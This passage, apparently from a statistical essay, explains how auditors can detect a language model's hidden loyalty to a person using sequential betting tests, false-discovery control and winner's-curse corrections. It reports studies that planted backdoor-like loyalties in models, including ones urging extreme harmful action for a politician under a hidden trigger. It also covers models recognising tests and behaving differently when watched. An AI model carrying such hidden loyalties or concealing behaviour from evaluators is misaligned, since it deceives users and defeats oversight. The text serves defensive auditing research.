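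This argument doesn't require independence, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages however the terms are related. The guarantee therefore holds even if executives of one company score high together. BH needs the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to give the same guarantee under any dependence.

The same argument covers data-driven allocation. A name's wealth does not change while the auditor queries other names, and each new bet is fair regardless of why he placed it, so he can choose the next name using a bandit algorithm, a hunch or a newspaper article.

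### The price in power

Suppose the auditor allows at most 600 queries per name and checks the wealth after every answer. The favored name reaches $40,000 within that limit in about 70% of audits, compared with 80% power for the fixed-size test. Getting back to 80% takes a limit of about 700 queries. If the model favors 100 names, e-BH needs a limit of roughly 430, against 343 for BH. (These are approximate calculations for the running example.)

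An auditor who checks the wealth only once, after 600 queries, loses the chance to stop early and still needs more favorable answers than the fixed-size test requires, 357 instead of 351. His power is about 61%.

In exchange, the auditor can stop early for a name that is clearly favored or continue past the limit if a name looks promising, neither of which the fixed-size test allows. He can also drop low-scoring names, as in Wald's test, without raising the risk of a false flag.

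*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) also reports that the false discovery rate of e-BH in general often falls far below the target, which wastes power. If the auditor knows how the e-values are distributed for innocent names, Wang and Ramdas recover some of the lost power by multiplying the e-values by a factor before the comparison. They report that factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in simple settings.

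### Auditing fairness by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, applied the gambler to audits of deployed models. Their auditor receives predictions for two groups of people and bets on the difference between them:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (prediction for group 0 − prediction for group 1)]

Before each new pair of predictions, an algorithm sets λ using the earlier pairs. Because λ is updated this way and can be negative, the auditor doesn't need to guess the size or direction of the unfairness. The number of pairs needed grows roughly as 1/Δ² × log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the gap between the groups.

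Experiments on data about credit defaults, US census records and health insurance compared the betting method with a permutation test repeated after each new batch. The permutation test flagged fair models far too often when it wasn't corrected for repeated looks. Halving its threshold for each new batch made it valid but slow. The betting method kept to its error rate and almost always detected unfair models soonest for a given rate of false alarms.

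In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting stayed valid, but even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded a 10% false-alarm rate because it relies on the data not changing over time. Betting is therefore useful for auditing a commercial model that its developer may update at any time. An update that affects both names equally leaves the bet fair if the auditor sends the two queries at about the same time.

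If the budget runs out before the wealth reaches the threshold, Chugg and colleagues let the auditor draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and flag the model if the wealth is at least U/α. This increases power and keeps the test valid, but the auditor may do it only once. It seems a poor idea when theAI audit would accuse a named person, because a different draw on the same evidence could clear that person.

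Chugg and colleagues' main test compares two groups, so an auditor of 2,000 names has to run one game per name. Zhou and colleagues instead have one gambler bet a single purse against whichever part of the model's behavior looks weakest. In some of their experiments, this reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. An auditor could likewise move a single purse from name to name and conclude that the model favors someone once the purse reaches $20. That would take about 150 queries if he bet on the principal from the start. However, the result would not show whether the model favors any particular name, and in a real search most of the bets would go to names it doesn't favor.

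### Names added during the audit

New suspects may emerge during an audit. The model might keep recommending an investment fund that nobody had put on the list, or a journalist might report that an engineer at the developer had worked for a foreign ministry. Each new suspect adds another chance of a false positive, and the auditor doesn't know in advance how many there will be.

The simplest solution is to reserve places. If the auditor expects no more than 500 additions, he sets N to 2,500 from the start and gives the unused places an e-value of zero. The threshold for a single flagged name rises from $40,000 to $50,000, which takes about 11 more queries to reach at the favored name's growth rate. The auditor therefore has little reason to reserve fewer places.

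Statisticians call the version without a limit online multiple testing. The auditor divides the error budget in advance among an endless sequence of places. He might give half of the 5% to the original 2,000 names and the other half to later additions, with the j-th addition getting a fraction 1/(j(j + 1)) of that second half. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many names he adds. Each original name now needs $80,000, or about 561 queries. The tenth addition needs $4,400, or about 417 queries, and the hundredth needs $404,000, or about 641 queries.

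Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, loosen these thresholds as discoveries accumulate. Their method, e-LOND, gives the t-th name in the sequence a fixed share γ_t of the budget and flags it if

e-value ≥ 1 / (q × γ_t × (number of names flagged so far + 1))

This procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the tests. In a search for one principal, it hardly differs from the fixed shares, because the number flagged stays at zero until the end.

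A method of this kind decides on each name when that name is tested. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) relaxes that restriction, so that later evidence can affect an earlier decision. This suits an audit, where the auditor doesn't need a final decision on the first name before testing the second. He should still be careful about when he announces results, since online control of the false discovery rate usually holds only at fixed times, according to *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024).

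Whichever rule the auditor uses, a new name starts with $1. He picked the investment fund because striking answers drew his attention to it, so those answers can't also count as evidence against it.

### When a language model runs the audit

An auditor may hand the search to a language-model agent that reads the answers, generates hypotheses and writes new prompts. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how often such agents are wrong by having generative models propose patterns in another model's behavior. With existing methods, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

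They then used half of the query budget for proposals and the other half to test those proposals with fresh queries and e-BH. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target but also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

An auditor who tracks wealth doesn't need fresh data for every choice the agent makes. The table sorts the main ones.

| Choice the agent makes after reading earlier answers | Condition for keeping the error rate |
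|---|---|
| Which listed name to query next, and when to stop | None |
| How much to bet | Set the bet before sending the query |
| Which prompt to send | Draw it from a fixed pool with known probabilities |
| Adding a name | Use a reserved place and start from $1 |
| Changing what counts as favorable, or merging two names | Collect fresh answers |
| Discarding refusals or garbled answers | Follow a rule written beforehand |

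The danger lies in choosing prompts based on earlier results. With the variation between prompts assumed earlier, about one prompt in six favors a given innocent name by at least 10 points. An agent that notices such a prompt and keeps sending it will reach $40,000 in 526 queries or fewer. The bets are unfair for this prompt because they were set to be fair on average across randomly drawn prompts.

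The auditor can let the agent concentrate on promising topics if the agent draws prompts at random and the auditor records the probabilities. Chugg and colleagues weight each answer by the prompt's probability in the original pool divided by its probability under the current policy. Suppose 10% of the pool concerns sanctions and the agent sends such prompts half the time. Answers about sanctions then get a weight of 0.2, and all others get 1.8. The bets have to be smaller to keep the wealth from going negative, so the test is slower.

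If the agent writes entirely new prompts, no such probabilities exist. The auditor can then treat everything so far as exploration, freeze the agent's prompt-writing instructions, generate a new pool and reset the wealth to $1. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), in which agents design successive tests of the same hypothesis, depends on a similar condition. Its proof multiplies the tests' e-values, which is valid if each has an expected value of at most 1 given all earlier data.

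The agent's choices also shouldn't change N, the number of names on the list. If it queries only 200 of the 2,000 names, N should still be 2,000. *CADS* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to propose genes for laboratory screens, requires the full registered list and gives every untested candidate an e-value of 1. If N counted only the names tested so far, an agent could test one name at a time and stop when one passed by chance, while N was still small. With 2,000 innocent names and unlimited queries, this could produce a false flag in about a third of audits.

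Madras and colleagues found a way to count only the hypotheses actually tested, but the agent can't read the answers to its queries. It learns only which of several preset bands a hypothesis's e-value falls in, and it can't return to a hypothesis once the e-value has passed a ceiling or the number of tests has reached a maximum. With 200 tested names, this method would lower the first threshold from 40,000 to 4,000 and save about 114 queries on the favored name. That gain is modest given that reading the answers is probably what the agent does best.

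Chen and colleagues add that the software computing the evidence should read the measurements directly and not rely on the agent's account of them. In an audit, a separate grader that doesn't know whom the agent suspects should likewise assign the scores.

### Models that react to the audit

All these guarantees assume that how the model answers a query doesn't depend on earlier queries. Madras and colleagues call this memoryless sampling and note that a fixed model satisfies it naturally. A commercial service might violate it by remembering earlier conversations, switching an account to another version of the model, or recognizing an audit from thousands of prompts that differ only in a name.

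If the provider responds by serving a neutral model, the audit loses power but flags no extra innocent names. False flags arise when the response depends on the name. An adaptive audit mostly queries the names it suspects, so anyone watching the traffic can identify them. A provider trying to protect the principal could start treating a heavily queried rival 10 points better, and the gambler would reach $40,000 after about 526 more queries. Nobody has reported this trick, and it would take considerable effort, but no statistical correction would catch it.

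Even without malice, it isn't enough for the bets to be fair on average across many audits. Chen and colleagues simulated corrupted measurements in two ways, with the same average rate of corruption. When each measurement had its own chance of corruption, false discoveries were very rare. When one random draw decided whether a whole campaign's measurements were corrupted, the false discovery rate rose about a hundredfold, to 4.7%. That was still below their 10% target, but the guarantee no longer applied. A provider that assigns an audit account to one model version for the whole audit could create a similar problem if that version happens to treat some names differently.

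The safest protection is for the auditor to run a fixed copy of the model on hardware he controls. If he can use only the public service, he can spread the queries over several accounts, mix them with ordinary traffic and query some control names as heavily as the suspects. If the heavily queried controls also begin to score higher, the service is probably reacting to the audit.

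## Loyalties that show only under particular conditions

In the running example, the favored name gains an average of 10 points across all the auditor's prompts. A loyalty that activates only under narrow conditions can have a far stronger effect when active and still be much harder to find.

Suppose the condition that triggers the loyalty holds in 1 prompt in 50. On those prompts, the model gives ordinary names the favorable outcome 10% of the time and the favored name 80%, a gain of 70 points. On all other prompts, it treats all names alike. Ordinary names average about 50% across the full set of prompts. The favored name's average gain is then 70/50, or 1.4 points.

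By the usual sample-size formula, a test at Bonferroni's threshold needs about 30,600 queries per name to detect this effect, or 61 million for the whole list. With the 600 queries that gave 80% power for a 10-point effect, power is only about 0.04%. If a share f of the prompts meets the condition and the effect on those prompts is d, the average effect is f × d. The number of queries needed is proportional to 1/(f × d)², so a condition half as common takes four times as many queries.

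### The value of a hint about the condition

The table shows how much various hints would save. It keeps the example's other assumptions and aims for 80% power.

| What the auditor knows | Queries per name | Queries in all |
|---|---|---|
| Only the list of 2,000 names | 30,600 | 61 million |
| The principal is one of 200 names | 23,800 | 4.8 million |
| The principal is probably one particular person | 7,900 | 7,900 |
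| The condition lies within a tenth of the prompts | 310 | 610,000 |
| The exact condition | 10 | 20,000 |

Narrowing the prompts to a tenth cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of 100, while narrowing the names to a tenth cuts it by a factor of about 13. Even an auditor with a single suspect needs 7,900 queries if he doesn't know when the loyalty shows. An auditor may therefore save more queries by spending time on what the principal would want from the model than by spending it on pruning the list of names.

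The auditor can also search for the condition and the principal together. Say he divides his prompts into 50 equal topics and the condition is exactly one of them. Testing every name on every topic takes 100,000 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.0000005. But on the right topic the gain is the full 70 points, so 13 queries per test are enough. That comes to 650 queries per name and 1.3 million in all, compared with the 61 million he would need if he averaged over the topics.

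Lamerton and Roger propose this kind of search but consider it too resource-intensive to do by brute force. They assume about 20 automated conversations per pair of condition and principal, which would mean 2 million conversations here. Single-answer queries take far fewer resources, and a sequential test would drop most pairs after two or three queries, bringing the total to roughly 250,000 queries.

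Guessing which topics trigger the loyalty is harder. If the loyalty instead depends on something that varies within every topic, such as the user's political views, the effect is equally diluted in each one, and splitting the prompts by topic does not increase statistical power.

### Outcomes that ordinary models never produce

If the auditor scores a behavior that the model never shows for ordinary names, seeing it once is enough, and the auditor doesn't have to measure a small difference between two rates. One such behavior might be advising a user to destroy records that would embarrass a candidate.

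If the condition holds in 2% of queries, and the behavior occurs 70% of the time when it holds and never otherwise, the behavior occurs in 1.4% of queries for the favored name. The chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − 0.014)ⁿ, which reaches 80% at 115 queries per name, or 230,000 queries for the whole list of 2,000 names. The number of queries needed is now inversely proportional to the rate, not to its square, so a condition half as common requires only twice as many.

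This advantage disappears quickly if ordinary names sometimes get the behavior too. The table is for a loyalty that adds 1.4 points to the ordinary rate, whatever that rate is. The middle column gives the number of queries needed for 80% power at a family-wise error rate of 5%.

| Ordinary rate of the behavior | Queries per name | Innocent names that show it at least once in 115 queries |
|---|---|---|
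| Never | 115 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 530 | about 220 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,800 | about 1,370 |
| 1 in 10 | 11,500 | nearly all |
| 1 in 2 | 30,600 | all |

If the behavior ordinarily occurs in 1 in 1,000 queries, one sighting is weak evidence, and the auditor has to see it six times in 530 queries before flagging a name.

Auditors also have difficulty showing that the ordinary rate is zero. Suppose an auditor sends 230,000 queries to a reference model and never sees the behavior. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 77,000 (at 95% confidence), and at that rate an audit of the same size would produce about three false sightings on average. After a first sighting, the auditor should therefore repeat the prompt with other names in the slot.

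This suggests scoring severe behavior where possible, since models often recommend people for jobs but rarely suggest crimes on their behalf. However, a loyalty may produce no severe behavior, for example if the principal only wants slightly kinder coverage. Scoring every answer for both a mild and a severe outcome takes no extra queries, though the auditor has to split the allowed error rate between the two tests.

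### Auditing models with a known loyalty

Lamerton and Roger built a narrow loyalty of this severe kind into three open models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and then audited them. Each model encourages users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already holds extreme views that would benefit the politician. The models acted on the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 2.5% of those that concerned the politician but didn't meet it.

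The audits covered five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level, they used five techniques to get the model to reveal its loyalty, such as asking it directly whom it serves, writing the first words of its answer, or letting it write both sides of the conversation. Each technique used ten prompts, each run three times, for 30 completions per model and level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate across models and techniques |
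|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition as well | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 0 to 17% |
| 5 | Both | 0 to 33% |

Nothing worked without the principal's name, even when the auditor had the activation condition.

However, a count of zero in 30 completions is compatible with any true rate up to about 9.5%, because at that rate the auditor would still see nothing 5% of the time. This limit assumes that the completions are independent. If the three completions of each prompt always agreed, there would be only ten independent observations and the limit would be about 26%. Pooling all 150 completions for one model at one level lowers the 9.5% limit to 2%, which is still above the 1.4% in the running example.

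The grader's instructions were also strict, requiring answers to give the politician, the condition and the behavior together. An auditor with a list of 2,000 names would find it useful to learn the politician alone.

### Automated audits and false positives

Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 audits for each model and level with Petri, an automated agent from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model and scores them. At the first four levels, the scores hardly distinguished the loyal models from untrained ones.

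Comparing 20 audits of one model with 20 of another can reliably detect only a very large difference. When rates are near 50%, they must differ by about 39 points for the comparison to have 80% power, even at the ordinary 5% threshold. At level 3, where Petri was given the condition but not the politician's name, 20 conversations could try only a handful of politicians, so its failure there is little evidence that a systematic search through a list would fail.

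At level 5, the researchers read the conversations and found the loyal behavior in 40 to 50% of audits of the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits when it had not been trained to have the loyalty, compared with 40% when it had. A weak model that will help with almost any extreme request will also help when the request benefits the politician. This model therefore had a high base rate of the behavior, even though it sounds like something no model should ever do.

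The direct techniques produced no false positives on untrained models, but only after the researchers had checked every flag by hand. Across all models, the automated grader flagged 106 answers, 71 of them correctly. An auditor who counts a single flagged answer as a detection therefore needs to check the flags by hand.

### Comparing the principal with other politicians

The comparison mentioned earlier, in which the real principal reached 18% and four other politicians 4 to 8%, comes from the 7-billion-parameter model. Lamerton and Roger used the direct techniques at level 5, with 50 completions for each name.

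Comparing the principal's 18% with the pooled rate for the four others gives a p-value of roughly 0.01. This p-value is good evidence if the auditor chose the suspect in advance, but it is far above the 0.000025 threshold for a list of 2,000 names. If every innocent name had a rate of 6%, about five would reach 18% or more by chance in 50 completions. Telling 18% from 6% across the whole list would take about 155 completions per name, or 310,000 in all. That is feasible, but only if the auditor already knows the condition under which the loyalty shows.

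The model whose loyalty spread to similar politicians acted for its own politician in 77% of the relevant conversations and for others in 19%, though grading errors probably inflate the second figure. It acted for one similar politician in 9 of 17 conversations but for a more distant one in none of 11. A swap test on such a model might flag the principal together with several allies, and the auditor would need many queries to tell which of them is the principal.

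The same model also encouraged extreme action in 39% of conversations with users who were hostile to its politician. Lamerton and Roger think it had learned to react to extreme content about him in general. An auditor who checked only whether the model acts when the politician's name comes up would have mistaken this for support, so a good test also has to score whom the action benefits.

### Amplifying a hidden preference

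Another approach is to try to expose the hidden preference without a list of names or topics. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted two harmless preferences in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one for owls and one for the soft drink Fanta. The model showed its preference when asked about animals or sodas, but hardly ever on other subjects.

Their method works as follows:

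1. Run the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary prompts that have nothing to do with the preference, and record the probabilities it assigns to each next token.
2. Attach a very small trainable add-on to the base model, leaving the base model itself unchanged.
3. Train the add-on so that the base model reproduces the suspect's probabilities.
4. Give the result to an automated auditor and ask it to find an unusual preference.

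The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the suspect model and its base. It mostly learns the strongest consistent difference, which here was the planted preference, without the model's tendency to conceal it. Larger add-ons learned both the preference and the concealment.

The researchers ran 30 audit sessions for each model and counted those that named the planted preference.

| Preference and auditor | Before amplification | After |
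|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Owls, second auditor | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta, second auditor | 17% | 67% |

The results were weaker on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, where Petri's rate rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

Talaei and colleagues argue against skipping the amplification, running many sessions on the original model and flagging it if any session finds something. In about a quarter of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. At that rate, the chance of at least one such report in ten independent sessions is 94%. They recommend counting how often separate sessions arrive at the same preference.

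Amplification makes this count much more informative. Suppose the auditor accepts a finding only if it turns up more often than a 25% artifact plausibly would. At the 5% level, that takes 13 of 30 sessions. A preference that appears in 37% of sessions passes about 30% of the time, and one that appears in 70% nearly always passes. (This assumes independent sessions. The actual ones reused five sets of instructions, so the true difference is less certain.)

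The method needs the suspect model's output probabilities and a copy of its base model, which an outside auditor of a commercial service usually won't have. It also relies on the preference affecting the probabilities on unrelated prompts. Talaei and colleagues expect it to work less well when the planted change is complicated, such as political framing. Lamerton and Roger's models barely differed from their originals in ordinary conversation, so detecting their loyalties would be a good test of the method.

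Even a partial success would help. If amplification brought up a handful of names, the auditor could test those few on fresh queries.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

If a behavior is too rare to appear in an affordable sample, the auditor may still be able to estimate how common it is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of producing a behavior even if it never does so during the test. They call this chance p the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for every test prompt, either from token probabilities or by repeated sampling, and convert it to a score:

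ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

log(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to prompts too rare for the test to include. From 900 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. When the prompts requested dangerous information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

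An auditor could make such a forecast for each name, but the method is poorly suited to secret loyalties. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use, and that the riskiest test prompts resemble the even riskier ones outside the test. A secret loyalty may instead appear abruptly when its activation condition is met. If the condition holds in 1 prompt in 10,000, a sample of 900 has only about a 9% chance of including such a prompt. Without one, the ten highest scores reflect ordinary variation, and the line extrapolates only that variation.

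A related method approaches the rare behavior in steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, generates similar prompts and repeats the process. The probability of the final behavior is the product of the steps' probabilities. For example, if each step keeps the top tenth, three steps reach a behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The paper estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries.

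This works because answer length varies gradually, so each step can bring the search closer. An auditor would need a similar graded score for loyalty, perhaps how warmly the model describes the candidate, that rises as the prompts approach the activation condition. The estimated probability also applies only to the artificial prompts that the method generates, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate in real use.

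*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and reweights the samples to estimate how often the original model gives harmful answers. This requires access to the model's internals. To search for a principal this way, an auditor would have to make a separate version of the model for each candidate, trained or steered to lean toward that candidate, which seems practical for a few candidates but hardly for 2,000.

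### When the model recognizes the test

An activation condition can include the absence of a test. The condition in Lamerton and Roger's models had three parts, one of which was evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use.

A model that treats all names alike whenever it takes a prompt for a test dilutes the measured effect, just as any other condition on its loyalty would. If it does so for a share s of the auditor's prompts, the effect is multiplied by 1 − s and the number of queries needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − s)². The 600 queries per name for a 10-point effect become 2,400 if the model recognizes half of the prompts, 60,000 if it recognizes 90%, and 6 million if it recognizes 99%. This lowers the audit's power but adds no false flags.

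Current models are good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. If that trend has continued, models released since then will be harder to audit with artificial prompts.

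Conventional tests are especially easy to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behavior. It labeled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. A swap test's near-identical prompts may be just as easy to spot.

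These figures show what a model can tell when asked, but it may not use that ability otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats the effect on safety behavior as a separate question and warns that results can mislead when researchers don't say which kind of awareness they measured. The values of s above are therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate. Evaluators still take the problem seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was being tested.

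An auditor can roughly estimate s by mixing audit prompts with real conversations and asking a fresh copy of the model to sort them. If the copy can't tell them apart, evaluation awareness probably isn't reducing the audit's power much.

Starting from real conversations seems to be the best way to lower s. Williams and colleagues took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model write the next answer. The model judged these to be tests about as rarely as it did real traffic. Outside auditors don't have such records, but the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, their estimates of how often models misbehave were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

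Prompts drawn from real conversations seldom meet a narrow condition. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million. In a swap test, the auditor can partly overcome this problem by selecting conversations on topics that matter to the likely principals. Searching a large public collection for discussions of sanctions might turn up only a hundred suitable conversations, but the auditor can put each of the 2,000 names into all of them.

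## Confirming a flagged name and interpreting a clean result

An audit ends with a short list of flagged names or with none, and both results are easy to overinterpret. A flagged name's score usually overstates how much the model favors that name, and a clean result may only mean that the auditor used the wrong names or prompts. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations in this section again assume that ordinary names have no effects of their own.

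### Why the top score is too high

Suppose the model favors nobody and the auditor sends 150 queries for each of 2,000 names. Each score has a standard error of 4.1 points. The highest of the 2,000 scores lies about 3.4 standard errors above the average, so the top name will look favored by about 14 points, more than the true 10-point effect in the running example. If the list also includes a principal with that 10-point effect, the principal ranks first only about one time in six.

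A name's score can be high because the model favors the name or because chance pushed the score up. An auditor who picks the highest score selects for both, which economists call the winner's curse.

A strict threshold doesn't remove the bias. With 600 queries per name, a name has to score at least 8.3 points above average to pass Bonferroni's threshold. A principal with a true effect of 10 points usually passes, and its average score when it does is 10.7 points, close to the true effect. A principal with a true effect of 5 points passes only 5% of the time, and its average score when it does is about 9 points, so the auditor would identify the right name but report almost twice the true effect.

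The bias can also make the follow-up too small. An auditor who takes a 14-point score at face value would calculate that 79 new queries are enough to confirm it with 80% power at the 5% level. If the true effect is 10 points, the power is only about 55%, so a failure to confirm would be weak evidence that the model doesn't favor the name.

### Testing flagged names on fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is to test the flagged names again and, as in the second stage of a two-stage design, count only the new answers. With a significance threshold of 0.1% per name and 95% power to detect a 10-point effect, each name takes about 560 queries. Five names take 2,800, which is negligible next to the 1.2 million queries of the original search. An auditor who suspects that the true effect is only 5 points would need 2,240 queries per name, which is still practical.

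The new queries need new prompts, which should be written by someone who has not seen the first results. A writer who knows that a certain minister did well on questions about official inquiries might unintentionally write more of them. The auditor should also mix the flagged names with unflagged ones so that graders cannot tell which names were flagged.

If the loyalty is narrow, a fresh set of general prompts may miss it. Suppose most of a name's high score came from prompts about sanctions. The auditor can narrow the claim to "the model favors this name when the subject is sanctions" and test it with new prompts on that subject only. This test is fair as long as the auditor fixes the claim and the number of queries before seeing any new answers.

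Under the 10% prior used earlier, a name that passed Bonferroni's threshold had about a 62% probability of being the principal. Passing a confirmation test this strong raises that probability to about 99.9%, and failing lowers it to about 7%. These figures account only for chance, so the second round needs the same matched controls and reference model as the first to rule out ordinary differences.

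### Correcting the original estimate

Sometimes the auditor can't send more queries, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model. The auditor then has to use the first scores for both selection and estimation, and can only correct them.

One correction is to shrink every score toward the average:

shrunk effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the names' true effects. If it is 3 points, as assumed earlier for ordinary names, a score of 14 points from 150 queries shrinks to about 5. Shrinkage works well on average across the whole list, but it assumes all the true effects come from one normal distribution. A planted loyalty is likely to be an outlier, so shrinkage can understate it. With 600 queries, a measured effect of 10 points would shrink to 6.8 even if the true effect were 10.

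*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) gives a correction that doesn't need such a curve. It uses the fact that the auditor picked this name only because its score beat the runner-up's. The corrected estimate is the true effect at which a score that beats the runner-up's is equally likely to fall above or below the observed score. The table applies this correction to a top score of 15 points from 150 queries.

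| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 15.0 points |
| 10 points | 14.2 points |
| 13 points | 10.5 points |
| 14.5 points | −7.7 points |

The score of a name far ahead of the rest needs hardly any correction. When the top two names nearly tie, the corrected estimate becomes erratic, so the last row is not good evidence that the model dislikes the winner. The confidence interval is also very wide in such cases, and *Valuing Winners* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that it can even be infinitely long. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It keeps the estimate within a cautious interval that allows for every name on the list. In this example, that interval extends about 19 points either side of the score.

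JOBSTART, a trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States, illustrates the problem. At one site, in San Jose, the program appeared to raise earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried to copy it at 12 other sites, the average effect was −$1,135, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In simulations based on the trial, the uncorrected estimate for the best site was too high 85 to 90% of the time. But San Jose was so far ahead of the other trial sites that correcting for this winner's curse changed its actual estimate by $3 at most, so the disappointing replication must have had other causes.

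The correction mattered much more for neighborhoods selected for children's later incomes. Across 50 areas, the hybrid method lowered the selected neighborhoods' average estimated advantage from 12.3 to 10.3 percentile points and widened the average confidence interval from 1.1 to 3.6 points. Intervals from shrinkage with a normal curve contained the true value from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

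Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that adding some randomness to the choice of winners gives shorter intervals than earlier methods. One intended use is estimating the abilities of the top models on a leaderboard.

All these methods estimate the effect for whichever name ranked first. They do not show that it is the right name, so an auditor who can still query the model should prefer fresh prompts.

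### Decoys and holdout data in JANUS

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a complete procedure for discovery and confirmation on a similar problem. They wanted to know what kinds of questions a language model tends to get wrong. A long list of possible error patterns creates the same difficulty as a long list of names. Their procedure, JANUS, has five steps:

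1. Divide the test questions into a discovery half and a holdout half.
2. In the discovery half, compare the model's error rates on questions with and without each listed property, such as a long input.
3. Shuffle the property labels among the questions to create decoys, which differ in error rate only by chance.
4. Select the properties whose differences exceed a threshold set with the decoys.
5. Confirm a property if its difference in the holdout half has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

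With L real properties and K decoys, the threshold is the lowest at which this estimate is no more than 10%:

estimated false share = (L/K) × decoys above the threshold / real properties above the threshold

They first tried JANUS on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. They had designed some questions to require more lookups, and the model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five more, four of which overlapped with it. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

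False reports were measured by shuffling the model's errors 50,000 times so that no pattern could be real. In the setting with 41 properties and 100 decoys, JANUS selected at least one false pattern in the discovery half 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The holdout check lowered these rates to 8.5% for JANUS and 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

JANUS did worse mainly because it had too few decoys. If a real property's difference is larger than those of all 100 decoys, the estimated false share is zero and the property passes. If all 141 differences were independent and equally variable, the largest would belong to one of the 41 real properties 29% of the time (41/141). Using 1,000 decoys reduced the false discovery rate to about 10%.

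On a list of 2,000 names, 100 decoys would be useless, because a real name would have the highest score 95% of the time even if the model favored nobody. With 2,000 decoys, this would still happen 50% of the time. Shuffled decoys require no queries, so an auditor can create tens of thousands of them, but the max-T test described earlier serves the same purpose with a guaranteed error rate.

A separate analysis of one benchmark also showed what looks like the winner's curse. Questions dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the others in the discovery half, but only 5 points lower in the holdout half. Repantis and colleagues point out that the smaller gap doesn't prove the true difference is zero.

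The public benchmarks had only 55 to 80 questions in each half, so statistical power was low. In simulations with a single real pattern, JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time when the true difference was 5, 10 or 15 points. The confirmation rate reached about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 37 points in two of the settings and 46 to 47 points in the third. The clean results on these benchmarks are therefore compatible with substantial error patterns.

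Requiring a minimum effect in the holdout data also limits power. If the true effect equals the minimum, the measured effect falls short about half the time, however many queries the auditor sends. An auditor looking for a 10-point effect should set the minimum well below 10 points and still apply a significance test, since a minimum alone doesn't control the rate of false flags.

### Better treatment and deliberate loyalty

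A confirmed effect shows only that the model treats a name better than comparable names on a certain kind of prompt. A secret loyalty is deliberate by definition, but a swap test can't establish who caused the behavior or why.

The auditor first needs to find out whether the model advances the person's interests or only associates him with good qualities. Both tendencies produce similar responses to most prompts, so the auditor needs prompts in which praise would hurt him. For example, a glowing reference might move a minister out of a powerful post. A model loyal to the minister should advise against the move, while one that only associates him with competence should write the reference.

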